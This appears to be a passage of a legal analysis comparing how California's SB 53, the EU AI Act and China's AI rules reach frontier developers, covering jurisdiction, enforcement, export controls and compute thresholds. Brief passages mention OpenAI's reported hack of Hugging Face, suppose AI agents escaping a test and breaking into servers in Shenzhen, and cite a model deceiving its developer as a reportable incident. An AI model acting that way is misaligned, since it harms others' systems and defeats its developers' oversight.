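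A Chinese developer might argue that SB 53 interferes with federal policy towards China in the same way. The developer would have to address *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), in which the Court upheld California's method of taxing multinational companies despite objections from foreign governments and parts of the executive branch. Congress had known about the method for years and had not stopped it. Overlapping disclosure duties are also much more common in international business than double taxation of the same property.

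*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) may be more useful to a foreign developer, though it rests on the President's power over foreign affairs. To help Holocaust survivors, California had ordered insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four because it conflicted with the President's policy of settling such claims through negotiation. SB 53 also requires disclosures about activities abroad, but a developer would need to show that they undermine a comparably clear federal policy. The federal government's general dislike of state AI laws probably isn't enough.

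### What courts and officials have decided so far

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on SB 53's territorial reach, and neither the Attorney General nor the Office of Emergency Services appears to have issued guidance on it. The closest lawsuits concern either other laws or companies with strong links to California.

xAI went to federal court in December 2025 to block AB 2013, the training-data law. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that it called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". In April 2026 the company also challenged Colorado's AI Act, according to Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*. SB 53 was not the target of either suit.

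California's own suit against OpenAI also has a different basis. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. Four advocacy groups filed a private suit under the Unfair Competition Law in the same month. In that suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, but no Chinese developer.

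Official comments on SB 53 have been about which incidents must be reported. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the act, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) covers a watchdog's earlier accusation that OpenAI broke the act when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

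Officials may still clarify who is covered. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026), lists which companies to cover among the decisions California faces in implementing SB 53. Some contributors to the report now have a direct interest in that decision, because one co-author has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

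### Three developers

Among developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold, SB 53's reach is clearest for a company headquartered in California and least clear for one that has never had an office there.

#### A developer headquartered in San Francisco

SB 53 binds developers based in San Francisco, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. California clearly has jurisdiction over them because they are at home there, even if they are incorporated in Delaware.

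If the developer trained its models in a Texas data centre or released one only in Japan, it could cite *Sullivan* and argue that the relevant conduct happened outside California. This would probably fail, because the act regulates decisions about what to publish and report, and the people who make those decisions work in San Francisco. The same reasoning applies to Google in Mountain View, Meta in Menlo Park and xAI's operation in Palo Alto, even though xAI now belongs to a company based in Texas.

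#### A US developer based in another state

Microsoft and Amazon are headquartered in Washington state but employ people and sell AI services in California. They are not "at home" in California under *Daimler*, so the Attorney General would need to connect the claim to their business in the state. That should be easy if the claim concerns a model that Californians use. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general has already sued OpenAI, a California company, over ChatGPT. The suit suggests that state officials don't regard distance as much of an obstacle, though filing it does not prove that the court has jurisdiction.

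The presumption against extraterritoriality should not help such a developer much either when it releases a model in California. The developer would have a better argument about a model it offers only in other states, or about its safety framework as a whole.

SB 53's whistleblower protections for employees are part of California's Labor Code, and after *Sullivan* a court would probably consider where the employee works. A safety researcher in Microsoft's California offices could very likely rely on them, while a colleague doing the same job in Redmond might have to rely on Washington state or federal law.

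#### A Chinese lab with only an app or downloadable weights

If a Chinese lab runs an app with many users in California, SB 53 probably applies to it. *Briskin* supports jurisdiction over a lab that puts software on Californians' phones, handles their data and may charge them. Even on a narrow reading of the act, the lab has deployed its model in California, so a Commerce Clause challenge looks much like the one that failed in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. A lab that blocked Californian users would have a much stronger argument that the act doesn't reach it, but few developers would block California and keep serving the rest of the US.

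A lab that only uploads its weights to a public repository has a real chance of staying outside the act, because it doesn't access anyone's device and may not know where people download the files. It could rely on *Pavlovich*, but California would reply that Pavlovich ran a non-commercial site, whereas an AI lab may give away weights to attract paying customers. That reply would be much stronger if the lab also sold API access to companies in Los Angeles. If the lab had no customers in California, it would probably win.

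EU law is more likely to reach this lab, since the Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as a way of placing it on the market. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, seems to recognise the problem. He told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" and that many of the open models people can already download come from overseas.

### Serving and collecting from a Chinese company

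Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates. A smaller Chinese lab could therefore have duties under the act but face no penalty under it for ignoring them. The Attorney General might be able to use the Unfair Competition Law instead, since it prohibits unlawful business practices. Its penalties are $2,500 per violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and a court can also order the company to stop.

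The state would first have to find out about the violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act gives California no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. All of these are less likely to uncover a violation at a lab whose staff are in Hangzhou. A subpoena may not help, because China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval.

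Next, the state would have to serve the lawsuit, or formally deliver it to the company. If the company has a subsidiary or agent in California that can legally accept the papers, the state can serve it there. Tencent and ByteDance have both had offices in the state. Without such a subsidiary or agent, California would have to follow the Hague Service Convention, a treaty that the United States and China have both joined. China does not accept service by post under the treaty, so California would send a Chinese translation of the papers to the Ministry of Justice in Beijing and wait, often for many months. The ministry could refuse if it thought the request threatened China's sovereignty or security. It could also argue that the treaty covers only "civil or commercial" matters and that a state's claim for penalties is neither.

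If the company received the papers and ignored them, or if six months passed without proof of delivery despite reasonable efforts, a California court could enter a default judgment. Collecting on it in China would be very hard, because courts generally refuse to collect another government's penalties. A court in Wuhan recognised a Los Angeles judgment in 2017, but that case was a private dispute over a share sale.

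California would have a better chance of collecting from money inside the United States. It could try to seize the company's American bank accounts, or payments that an app store or cloud company in the state owed the company. A lab that gives away its model weights and earns nothing in America would have little for the state to seize.

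## Whom do China's generative AI rules cover, and do they follow Chinese models abroad?

China's Interim Measures cover anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. They don't apply to Chinese models offered abroad, such as DeepSeek's service for users in Berlin. They would apply to an American chatbot that opened to users in Shanghai, but the leading American developers don't offer their services in the mainland, so the only frontier developers the Measures bind are Chinese. China regulates some of what its developers do abroad through other laws, chiefly its controls on technology exports.

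### A rule about services

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) cover the use of generative AI to provide text, pictures, audio, video or other content to the public within China's territory (Article 2). The Library of Congress' *China* (2023) describes this as the public of mainland China, so the measures do not cover a service offered only in Hong Kong. Article 2 also excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without serving the domestic public.

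The April 2023 draft was less clear than the final text about whether the rules covered training a model or only offering one. Its opening words, as translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), covered "the research, development, and use" of generative AI products, but the draft also mentioned services to the public. The final text drops research and development from the main sentence.

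The drafters also narrowed the filing duty. The draft would have required a security assessment and an algorithm filing before any generative AI product served the public. Article 17 of the final text requires them only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". Chinese internet regulators have applied this phrase since 2018 to forums, livestreams, chat groups and other services through which people can spread opinions or organise. The CAC reads it broadly enough to include the big public chatbots, although a chatbot that answers one person at a time is not an obvious example.

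Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to offer a generative AI service, including through a programmable interface. A developer can therefore be a provider without running its own app. Article 2 still requires that the service be offered to the public, but the Measures don't define "public". In *要点解析丨《生成式人工智能服务管理办法(征求意见稿)》(双语)*, the law firm Zhong Lun asked whether, under the draft, a company that serves only business customers is serving the public. Inside Privacy's *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI* noted that the draft did not distinguish between consumers and businesses.

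The final text settles only part of that question. If Tencent ran a model for a single bank and only the bank's analysts used it, the exclusion would very likely apply. An API that any programmer in China can sign up for looks much more like a public service, particularly if customers use it to build apps for consumers.

Zhong Lun was also certain that, even under the draft, the location of the provider and its servers didn't matter. It was less sure what "facing" the mainland public meant, since the Chinese verb could mean that a company had aimed its service at people there or only that they could reach it. The final text uses a plainer word for "to", which doesn't settle the question. The CAC has little need to settle it, because it can have a foreign website blocked under either reading.

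### Filing as evidence of who is covered

A company files through the CAC's office in its province or city, and the national CAC publishes the results. According to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 generative AI services had completed a filing by 31 October 2026, 133 of them in the previous two months. Another 955 apps and features had completed a lighter local registration for products that call a model someone else has already filed. Providers must display the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently in the product or on its details page, so users can usually see which model an app uses.

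These totals are far larger than the number of frontier developers in China. The Measures have no minimum for compute, revenue or users, so a small company with a modest model can need a filing just as ByteDance does. All seven Chinese developers introduced earlier serve the mainland public, so the Measures bind them all.

A filing is evidence that the CAC treats a service as covered, but the lack of one proves little, because the company may serve only businesses, rely on another firm's filing, or be breaking the rules. The filing applies to the service and does not give the model a general licence. A developer that has filed a chatbot in Beijing does not have the CAC's permission to release the same model in Brazil, and the Measures don't require it.

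### When a Chinese lab serves users abroad

The Measures do not apply when a Chinese lab runs an app for foreign users, sells API access to foreign companies or puts its weights on a foreign website. The CAC could not use Article 17 to demand a filing for an app available only in Europe. If a lab offers one app to everyone, the Measures apply because the app has mainland users, but the lab may run a separate version for the rest of the world.

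The Measures regulate services that generate content, and model weights generate nothing until somebody runs them. A lab that only publishes weights is therefore probably not a provider, even if people in China download them. Anyone who runs the model as a public service in China would be a provider. But the Measures contain no exemption for open-source models, and most Chinese labs that publish weights also run a chatbot in China.

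The Chinese rules still affect what foreign users get. Article 7 requires providers to use lawfully sourced data and to improve its quality, in pre-training as well as later training. Article 4 forbids content that, for example, incites subversion of state power or damages the national image. A lab that trains one model for all its markets will build much of its compliance with these articles into the weights, so a user in Canada may get the same refusals on Chinese politics as a user in Chengdu. Researchers found such refusals in DeepSeek's R1 soon after its release in January 2025, even when they ran the weights on their own machines. No Chinese law required DeepSeek to keep those refusals in the version it published, and other companies have since released versions with many of them trained out.

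### Foreign services in mainland China

Article 20 applies to generative AI services provided in China from abroad. If a service doesn't comply with Chinese law, including the Measures, the CAC notifies other agencies so that they can take "technical measures and other necessary measures", which means they can block it. The article also confirms that the Measures cover foreign providers, since it would make little sense if they covered only companies in China.

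Unlike the EU AI Act, the Measures don't require a foreign provider to appoint a representative or set fines tied to worldwide revenue. For most breaches, Article 21 refers to penalties in other laws. Where those laws have none, the authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. These sanctions suit companies with an office in China, and only blocking works against those without one.

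A foreign developer would find it difficult to comply. It would need a local office of the CAC to accept its filing, which in practice probably means setting up a Chinese company. Article 23 subjects it to China's licensing and foreign-investment rules, which have long capped foreign ownership of many online services at 50 percent, though pilot schemes in a few cities have relaxed this since 2024. Under Article 19, it would have to explain to inspectors on request where its training data came from, how much it used, how people labelled the data and how the algorithm works. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish most of this information.

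#### Which American developers are absent

None of the leading American developers runs a general chatbot for the mainland public under its own name. OpenAI has never supported ChatGPT in mainland China, including when it launched the chatbot in November 2022, eight months before the CAC issued the Measures. Many Chinese programmers used its API through proxies anyway. In June 2024 OpenAI told them it would block API traffic from unsupported regions, and it began doing so on 9 July.

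Anthropic did not support China either, but subsidiaries of Chinese companies could still sign up from countries such as Singapore. In September 2025 it excluded any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region. Because the rule is based on ownership, it covers companies outside China that a block on connections from China would miss. Anthropic cited legal, regulatory and security risks, including that Chinese authorities could force such companies to share data.

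Google does not offer its Gemini app or API in mainland China, where the authorities have blocked most Google services for over a decade. They have also blocked X, which carries xAI's Grok, and have blocked Facebook since 2009. Meta's Llama is a partial exception because Chinese developers have downloaded its weights and built on them, but this does not mean that Meta offered a service to the Chinese public.

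When OpenAI tightened its API block in 2024, Microsoft said eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, from data centres outside the mainland. That October, it limited the offer to business customers. The Measures probably don't apply if those businesses use the models only internally. A business that built a public chatbot on the models would need a filing and would have trouble getting one.

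The Measures are unlikely to be the main reason American developers are absent from China, since OpenAI's exclusion of the country predates them and Anthropic's 2025 policy rests largely on worries about Chinese state access and military use. A developer that decided to enter China would still have to meet the Measures and get past the network block. The fact that people in China reach ChatGPT through VPNs is weak grounds for treating OpenAI as a provider to the mainland public, since OpenAI tries to keep them out. Regulators have instead pursued local resellers. In 2024, for example, officials in Chongqing acted against a company that had offered ChatGPT to the public without a security assessment.

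#### Has any foreign model completed a filing?

No model from an American or European frontier developer appears to have completed a filing. The CAC's totals don't separate Chinese from foreign developers, but approval for GPT, Gemini or Claude would have been major news. In its February 2024 security requirements, the national standards committee also told providers who build on another company's foundation model to use one that had already completed a filing, which ruled out putting a Chinese brand on an unfiled American model.

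Foreign manufacturers have responded by using different models in China. Samsung launched its Galaxy S24 phones in January 2024 with Google's Gemini in most countries and Baidu's ERNIE in mainland China. Apple offers ChatGPT on its phones elsewhere, but in February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said Apple would use his company's AI for iPhones in China. BMW chose Alibaba's Qwen for its Chinese cars. Tesla put xAI's Grok in its American cars in 2025 but turned to DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao for the voice assistant in its Chinese cars, even though Elon Musk runs both Tesla and xAI.

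These companies can have duties in China because they offer an AI feature to the public there, but the American developers whose models they left out have no such duties.

### Chinese laws with a longer reach

Several other Chinese rules apply to AI companies. Some use much the same test as the Interim Measures, while others expressly extend to conduct abroad.

| Rule | What brings a company under it | Conduct abroad |
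|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026 | Building, running or using a network in China | Covered if it endangers China's cybersecurity |
| Data Security Law (2021) | Handling data in China | Covered if it harms China's national security, the public interest, or the rights of Chinese citizens or organisations |
| Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | Handling personal information in China | Covered if the purpose is to serve people in China or analyse their behaviour |
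| Deep synthesis rules (2023) | Providing, or giving technical support to, an online service in China that generates content | Not covered as such |
| Labelling rules (September 2025) | Providing an online service that the generative AI, deep synthesis or algorithm rules already cover | Not covered as such |
| Rules on human-like AI services (drafted December 2025) | Offering the mainland public an AI that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally | Not covered as such |
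| Technology export controls (AI additions drafted October 2026) | Transferring listed technology out of China | Covered where technology leaves China or comes under foreign control |

The amended Cybersecurity Law has a new article on AI, but it mostly commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical norms and strengthening safety supervision, and gives developers few concrete duties. The change to the law's foreign reach matters more. It now covers any foreign activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, not just attacks on critical infrastructure, and the authorities can freeze assets if the consequences are serious. An American developer whose agents escaped a test and broke into servers in Shenzhen could be covered even if it had no Chinese customers.

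The Personal Information Protection Law resembles the EU's approach most closely. A foreign company that handles personal information to serve people in China must set up an office or appoint a representative there. Training a model abroad on Chinese web pages probably doesn't meet this test, unless the developer means to offer the model in China or to profile people there. The law also applies to a Chinese lab that stores foreigners' chats on servers in China, because its basic test is where the information is handled, regardless of the users' nationality. Chinese data law can therefore apply to a German user's DeepSeek chats even though the Interim Measures don't cover the service she uses.

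The labelling rules require providers to put visible marks on much AI-generated content and add hidden ones to a file's metadata. They don't cover an app that a Chinese lab offers only abroad. The rules on human-like services, such as AI companions, also apply only in China. The CAC's filing totals for September and October 2026 include one such service, which suggests that companion apps follow the same filing procedure as other generative AI.

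The deep synthesis rules come closer to regulating developers. They took effect in January 2023 and cover software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. They bind both the companies that face users and the "technical supporters" that supply the underlying technology. A supporter must manage its training data and regularly review its algorithms, and it must also make filings if its technology has the capacity to influence opinion. A developer in Hangzhou that sells its model only to other companies for their apps can therefore have duties even if it never deals with the public. However, the rules reach a developer only if its technology supports an online service in China, so training a model does not by itself bring a developer under them.

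### Export controls

China's controls on technology exports apply whether or not a developer offers a public service. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts, with comments open until 15 November. They also introduced a temporary duty that applied immediately. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the deal with the commerce ministry, including the recipient, destination and expected price.

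Three kinds of deal always need registration: transfers of the technology's ownership to someone abroad, licences to use Chinese technology abroad, and changes that put the technology's owner or actual controller in foreign hands. Deals already under way also need registration.

According to 荣 (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft would restrict the export of a model's core technology if the model took at least 10^26 operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten most capable in the world. Any one of these would be enough. The draft would also restrict a model of any size trained on what Chinese law calls "important data", and would ban its export outright if the developer had used the more sensitive "core data". The compute threshold matches SB 53's, but the Chinese controls apply only when the technology leaves the country.

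#### What counts as leaving the country

Selling access to a model from servers in China does not count as exporting it. A ministry spokesperson told 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that whether the controls apply depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The controls do not cover API calls, apps, websites or lightweight versions that run on a user's device, even if these rely on a restricted model, but they do cover deploying such a model on servers abroad. A company that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence, which the spokesperson described as almost instant.

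The location of the servers therefore matters here, although it makes no difference under the Interim Measures. Suppose Alibaba has a closed model above the threshold. It could answer requests from Jakarta using a data centre in Hangzhou without an export licence. If it moved the weights to its own data centre in Singapore, it would need a licence but could expect to get one automatically. If it gave the weights to an American cloud company, it would probably have to make a full application.

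The draft treats open-weight models leniently. It excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic publication, and new open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences. By 荣's account, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters, but only ERNIE is closed and therefore ineligible for the exclusion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and would be restricted because of its global ranking if DeepSeek had not already published its weights.

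A new release differs from an old one because its weights are not yet public when the developer decides to publish them. DeepSeek and MiniMax seem to have treated their releases as new in this sense. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported on 22 October that both had completed registration, then released models openly and licensed them for use abroad. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called this state approval. The Chinese post refers only to registration, which is a weaker step. Foreigners had also long been using both companies' models, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out about DeepSeek.

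The leniency may not be worth much. Labs still need a licence, even if it is automatic, and a ministry that knows about each release beforehand can more easily object to one. But Beijing has good reason not to object often, because open weights have won Chinese labs much of their foreign following.

Of the Chinese rules discussed here, the export controls come closest to binding developers simply for developing a model, but they regulate transactions rather than training. A lab in Beijing that trained a large model and offered it to nobody in China would fall outside the Interim Measures. It would still have to register before selling the weights to a buyer in Dubai. If it kept the model in China, it would have no duty under the export controls.

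#### Companies that move abroad

China prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up that built a popular AI agent in China, even though the company had moved to Singapore. Manus launched the agent in the spring of 2025 and moved its headquarters and core staff that summer. In December Meta announced that it would buy the company, for $2 billion to $2.5 billion by 荣's account. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. In August Manus announced that it had ended the deal and was operating as an independent company again.

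The office used its power over foreign investment, not the Interim Measures. It treated the deal as a foreign purchase of a Chinese business, although Manus was by then based in Singapore. Researchers at Fudan University had criticised this kind of relocation as a way to shed a company's Chinese origins before a sale.

The rules became more explicit when State Council regulations on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. 荣 describes them as a way to control where AI companies' people and shares go, while the export catalogue controls the technology. A founder repeating Manus's route would now probably have to register when the Chinese company assigned its code to a Singaporean one, if the code is in the catalogue, and again when a foreign buyer took control. Technology that a team develops from scratch after leaving China is harder to classify, because only the engineers' knowledge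 crossed the border and the announcement's list of registrable deals does not mention people moving abroad.

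## Which developers are large enough to be covered?

The EU AI Act normally places its heaviest duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and its heavier duties also depend on the developer's revenue. About a dozen developers had reached the EU threshold by mid-2025. Far fewer have clearly passed California's, and Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year were below it. China's Interim Measures have no size test.

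| Rule | Line | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose AI model | About 10^23 FLOP, as an indication | The provider's basic duties |
| EU: model with systemic risk | Above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Extra duties for that model |
| SB 53: frontier model | Above 10^26 operations | Whether the company is a frontier developer, and which models need reports |
| SB 53: large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, including affiliates | Safety framework, risk summaries and civil penalties |
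| China: Interim Measures | No compute or revenue line; a service's capacity to influence public opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and filing |

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which most state bills have followed, according to CSIS. At the time it was about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4, so it applied only to future models. In the same months, EU negotiators chose a threshold that GPT-4 had already passed.

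### The EU's two lines

The lower EU compute threshold is only a guide. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below it may still qualify if its abilities are unusually broad.

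Article 51 of the Act covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model above the upper line, 10^25 FLOP, has them. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the line or learning that it will. Since a developer plans its compute budget before a large training run, the duty to notify can arise well before the model exists.

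Under Article 52, a provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing, along with its notification, that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the top tier. Rebuttal should become easier for models just above the threshold, because the Act compares them with the most advanced models, which keep improving. A model that performed like GPT-4 would be far behind the leaders in 2026. But the word "exceptionally" suggests that the drafters expected few providers to succeed.

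The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission has to consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

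The EU can use designation to deal with a small but very capable model, but California has no similar mechanism. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the act covered. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

### One large model is enough for SB 53

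SB 53 classifies companies as well as models. Under the enacted text on AGORA, a company qualifies as a frontier developer if it has trained even one model using more than 10^26 operations, and the definition sets no time limit. A company that trained such a model in early 2025, before the act existed, still qualifies.

A company also becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the compute threshold. Its status is less clear if it plans to use 2 × 10^26 operations but abandons the run at 5 × 10^25. It had the required intent when it started but never produced a frontier model, so it could reasonably argue that it stopped being a frontier developer when it abandoned the run.

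The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. Reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for good answers or completed tasks, can take a large share of the compute. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by stopping the original run at 9 × 10^25 operations and doing the rest of the training later.

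The EU count is broader in one respect, because Recital 111 of the AI Act includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which SB 53 doesn't mention. This matters when a developer uses a very large model to write training material for a smaller one, which can then gain some of the larger model's abilities with much less training compute.

Under the act, a frontier developer's transparency and incident reports cover only its frontier models, as does a large developer's safety framework. Frontier developers also must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large ones must add risk assessments to their transparency reports and send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their frontier models internally.

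A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations needs no transparency report, even if its developer has another model above the threshold. The act encourages companies to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require them to.

The whistleblower rules are an exception. They define catastrophic risk in terms of any "foundation model", the act's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model of any size. The rules therefore protect a frontier developer's safety staff when they report a serious danger from any of its models, including smaller ones.

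The act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. However, safety staff at a smaller frontier developer could still sue it for retaliation, and a court could order the developer to stop retaliating and to pay their legal fees.

The act's basic duties have applied since 1 January 2026, regardless of a developer's revenue. CSIS, however, says that the act covers only developers with revenue above $500 million and that it starts in January 2027.

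### How many models pass each line

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the number of models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP at no fewer than 324 as of May 2025. Many came from companies and universities far from the frontier.

For the upper EU line, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly known models at 10^25 FLOP or more, in data that run to mid-2025. They came from twelve developers:

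| Developer | Models at 10^25 FLOP or more | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, o3 |
| Google | 6 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Veo 3 |
| Anthropic | 5 | Claude 3 Opus, Claude Opus 4 |
| Meta | 2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
| xAI | 2 | Grok 2, Grok 3 |
| Mistral | 2 | Mistral Large 2 |
| Zhipu | 2 | GLM-4, GLM-4-Plus |
| Inflection | 2 | Inflection-2 |
| ByteDance | 1 | Doubao-pro |
| Huawei | 1 | Pangu Ultra |
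| Nvidia | 1 | Nemotron-4 340B |
| Saudi Aramco | 1 | Metabrain |

Epoch could not rule out another 22 models. It gave its highest confidence rating to only nine of the 33 estimates, because most developers don't publish their compute. When a developer discloses a model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch can calculate the compute fairly well. Otherwise, it often estimates compute from benchmark scores, assuming that models with similar scores probably took similar compute.

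Epoch tested the benchmark method on models whose true compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. The method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which is above the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times its actual compute.

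Counts of models above 10^26 are much smaller and less consistent. CSIS, citing Epoch's data for May 2026, counted three (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5), and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. In Epoch's earlier list, GPT-4.5 was below 10^26, at 6.4 × 10^25, and Claude Opus 4 was above it, at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26. Only Grok 3 is clearly above 10^26 in both.

CSIS counted about eighteen models above 10^25, which is also well below Epoch's earlier count of 33, although developers released many models in between. Eight of Epoch's 33 had no numerical estimate, which may explain part of the gap. Neither count is a good guide to how many models the AI Office supervises, because providers notify the Office from their own records and the Office also has to consider whether each model is on the EU market.

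In May 2026, CSIS found three models above 10^26 FLOP, far fewer than forecasters had expected in 2025. Epoch's median projection was about ten notable models above that threshold by 2026 and around thirty by the start of 2027. Its pessimistic scenario for the start of 2027 was ten. Developers may have crossed the threshold without disclosing it, or they may have needed less compute than the forecasters assumed.

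### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic has provided evidence that developers now need less compute than outsiders thought. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to data from OpenAI by publishing similar data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, showing how well Anthropic's models predict text after the first stage of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP and said that outside estimates of their compute have typically been too high.

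In many cases the models used "considerably less", according to a statement quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The same post reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. This makes the figure close to the total that SB 53 uses. The EU total remains uncertain because his reported clarification doesn't mention compute used to generate synthetic data.

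The disclosure doesn't exempt Anthropic from SB 53, because "most" implies that at least one 2026 model exceeded the threshold, and a developer needs only one such model to be covered. Anthropic also published a compliance framework for the act in December 2025, so it evidently considers itself covered. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from hardware and prices, replied to the LessWrong post that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable probably used more than 10^26 and Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less. He had previously estimated about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series, so even a careful outside estimate may have been several times too high.

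SB 53 requires no transparency report or incident reports for Claude models below the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold. Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway, but it could stop doing so for these models without breaking this part of the act.

McCandlish also blamed the compute threshold for leaving OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face outside the rules. That is possible but hard to confirm, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't know other developers' training figures. The state official who said the incident "did not meet the threshold" may instead have meant the act's definition of a critical safety incident, which generally requires death, injury, catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its developer.

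### Whose revenue counts

Revenue alone does not bring a company under SB 53. Microsoft and Amazon each earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but they are frontier developers only if they have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer with $500 million in revenue is a large frontier developer. Legislators first considered a threshold of $100 million, which an earlier California State Assembly committee analysis described as a way to avoid overburdening small startups.

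The test uses gross revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company's status can change each January. It includes the revenue of affiliates, which the act defines as persons that directly or indirectly control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it. The act doesn't define control, but a minority investment probably doesn't amount to control without special voting or management rights.

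#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind clearly meets the revenue threshold because Alphabet owns all of it. Alphabet's revenue counts in full and is several hundred times the threshold. It doesn't matter that DeepMind receives little money from outside customers or that its head office is in London.

#### xAI within SpaceX

SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, earns billions of dollars a year from rocket launches and satellite internet. But coverage in 2026 depends on revenue from 2025, when the two were separate companies. The act doesn't specify whether to count the 2025 revenue of a company that became an affiliate in 2026.

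The answer makes no practical difference to whether xAI is large enough to be covered. Elon Musk already controlled both companies in 2025, which probably made them affiliates before the merger. xAI had also owned the social network X since March 2025, and X's revenue alone very probably exceeded $500 million.

#### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund company. Liang Wenfeng controls both companies, so they are affiliates regardless of which one owns shares in the other.

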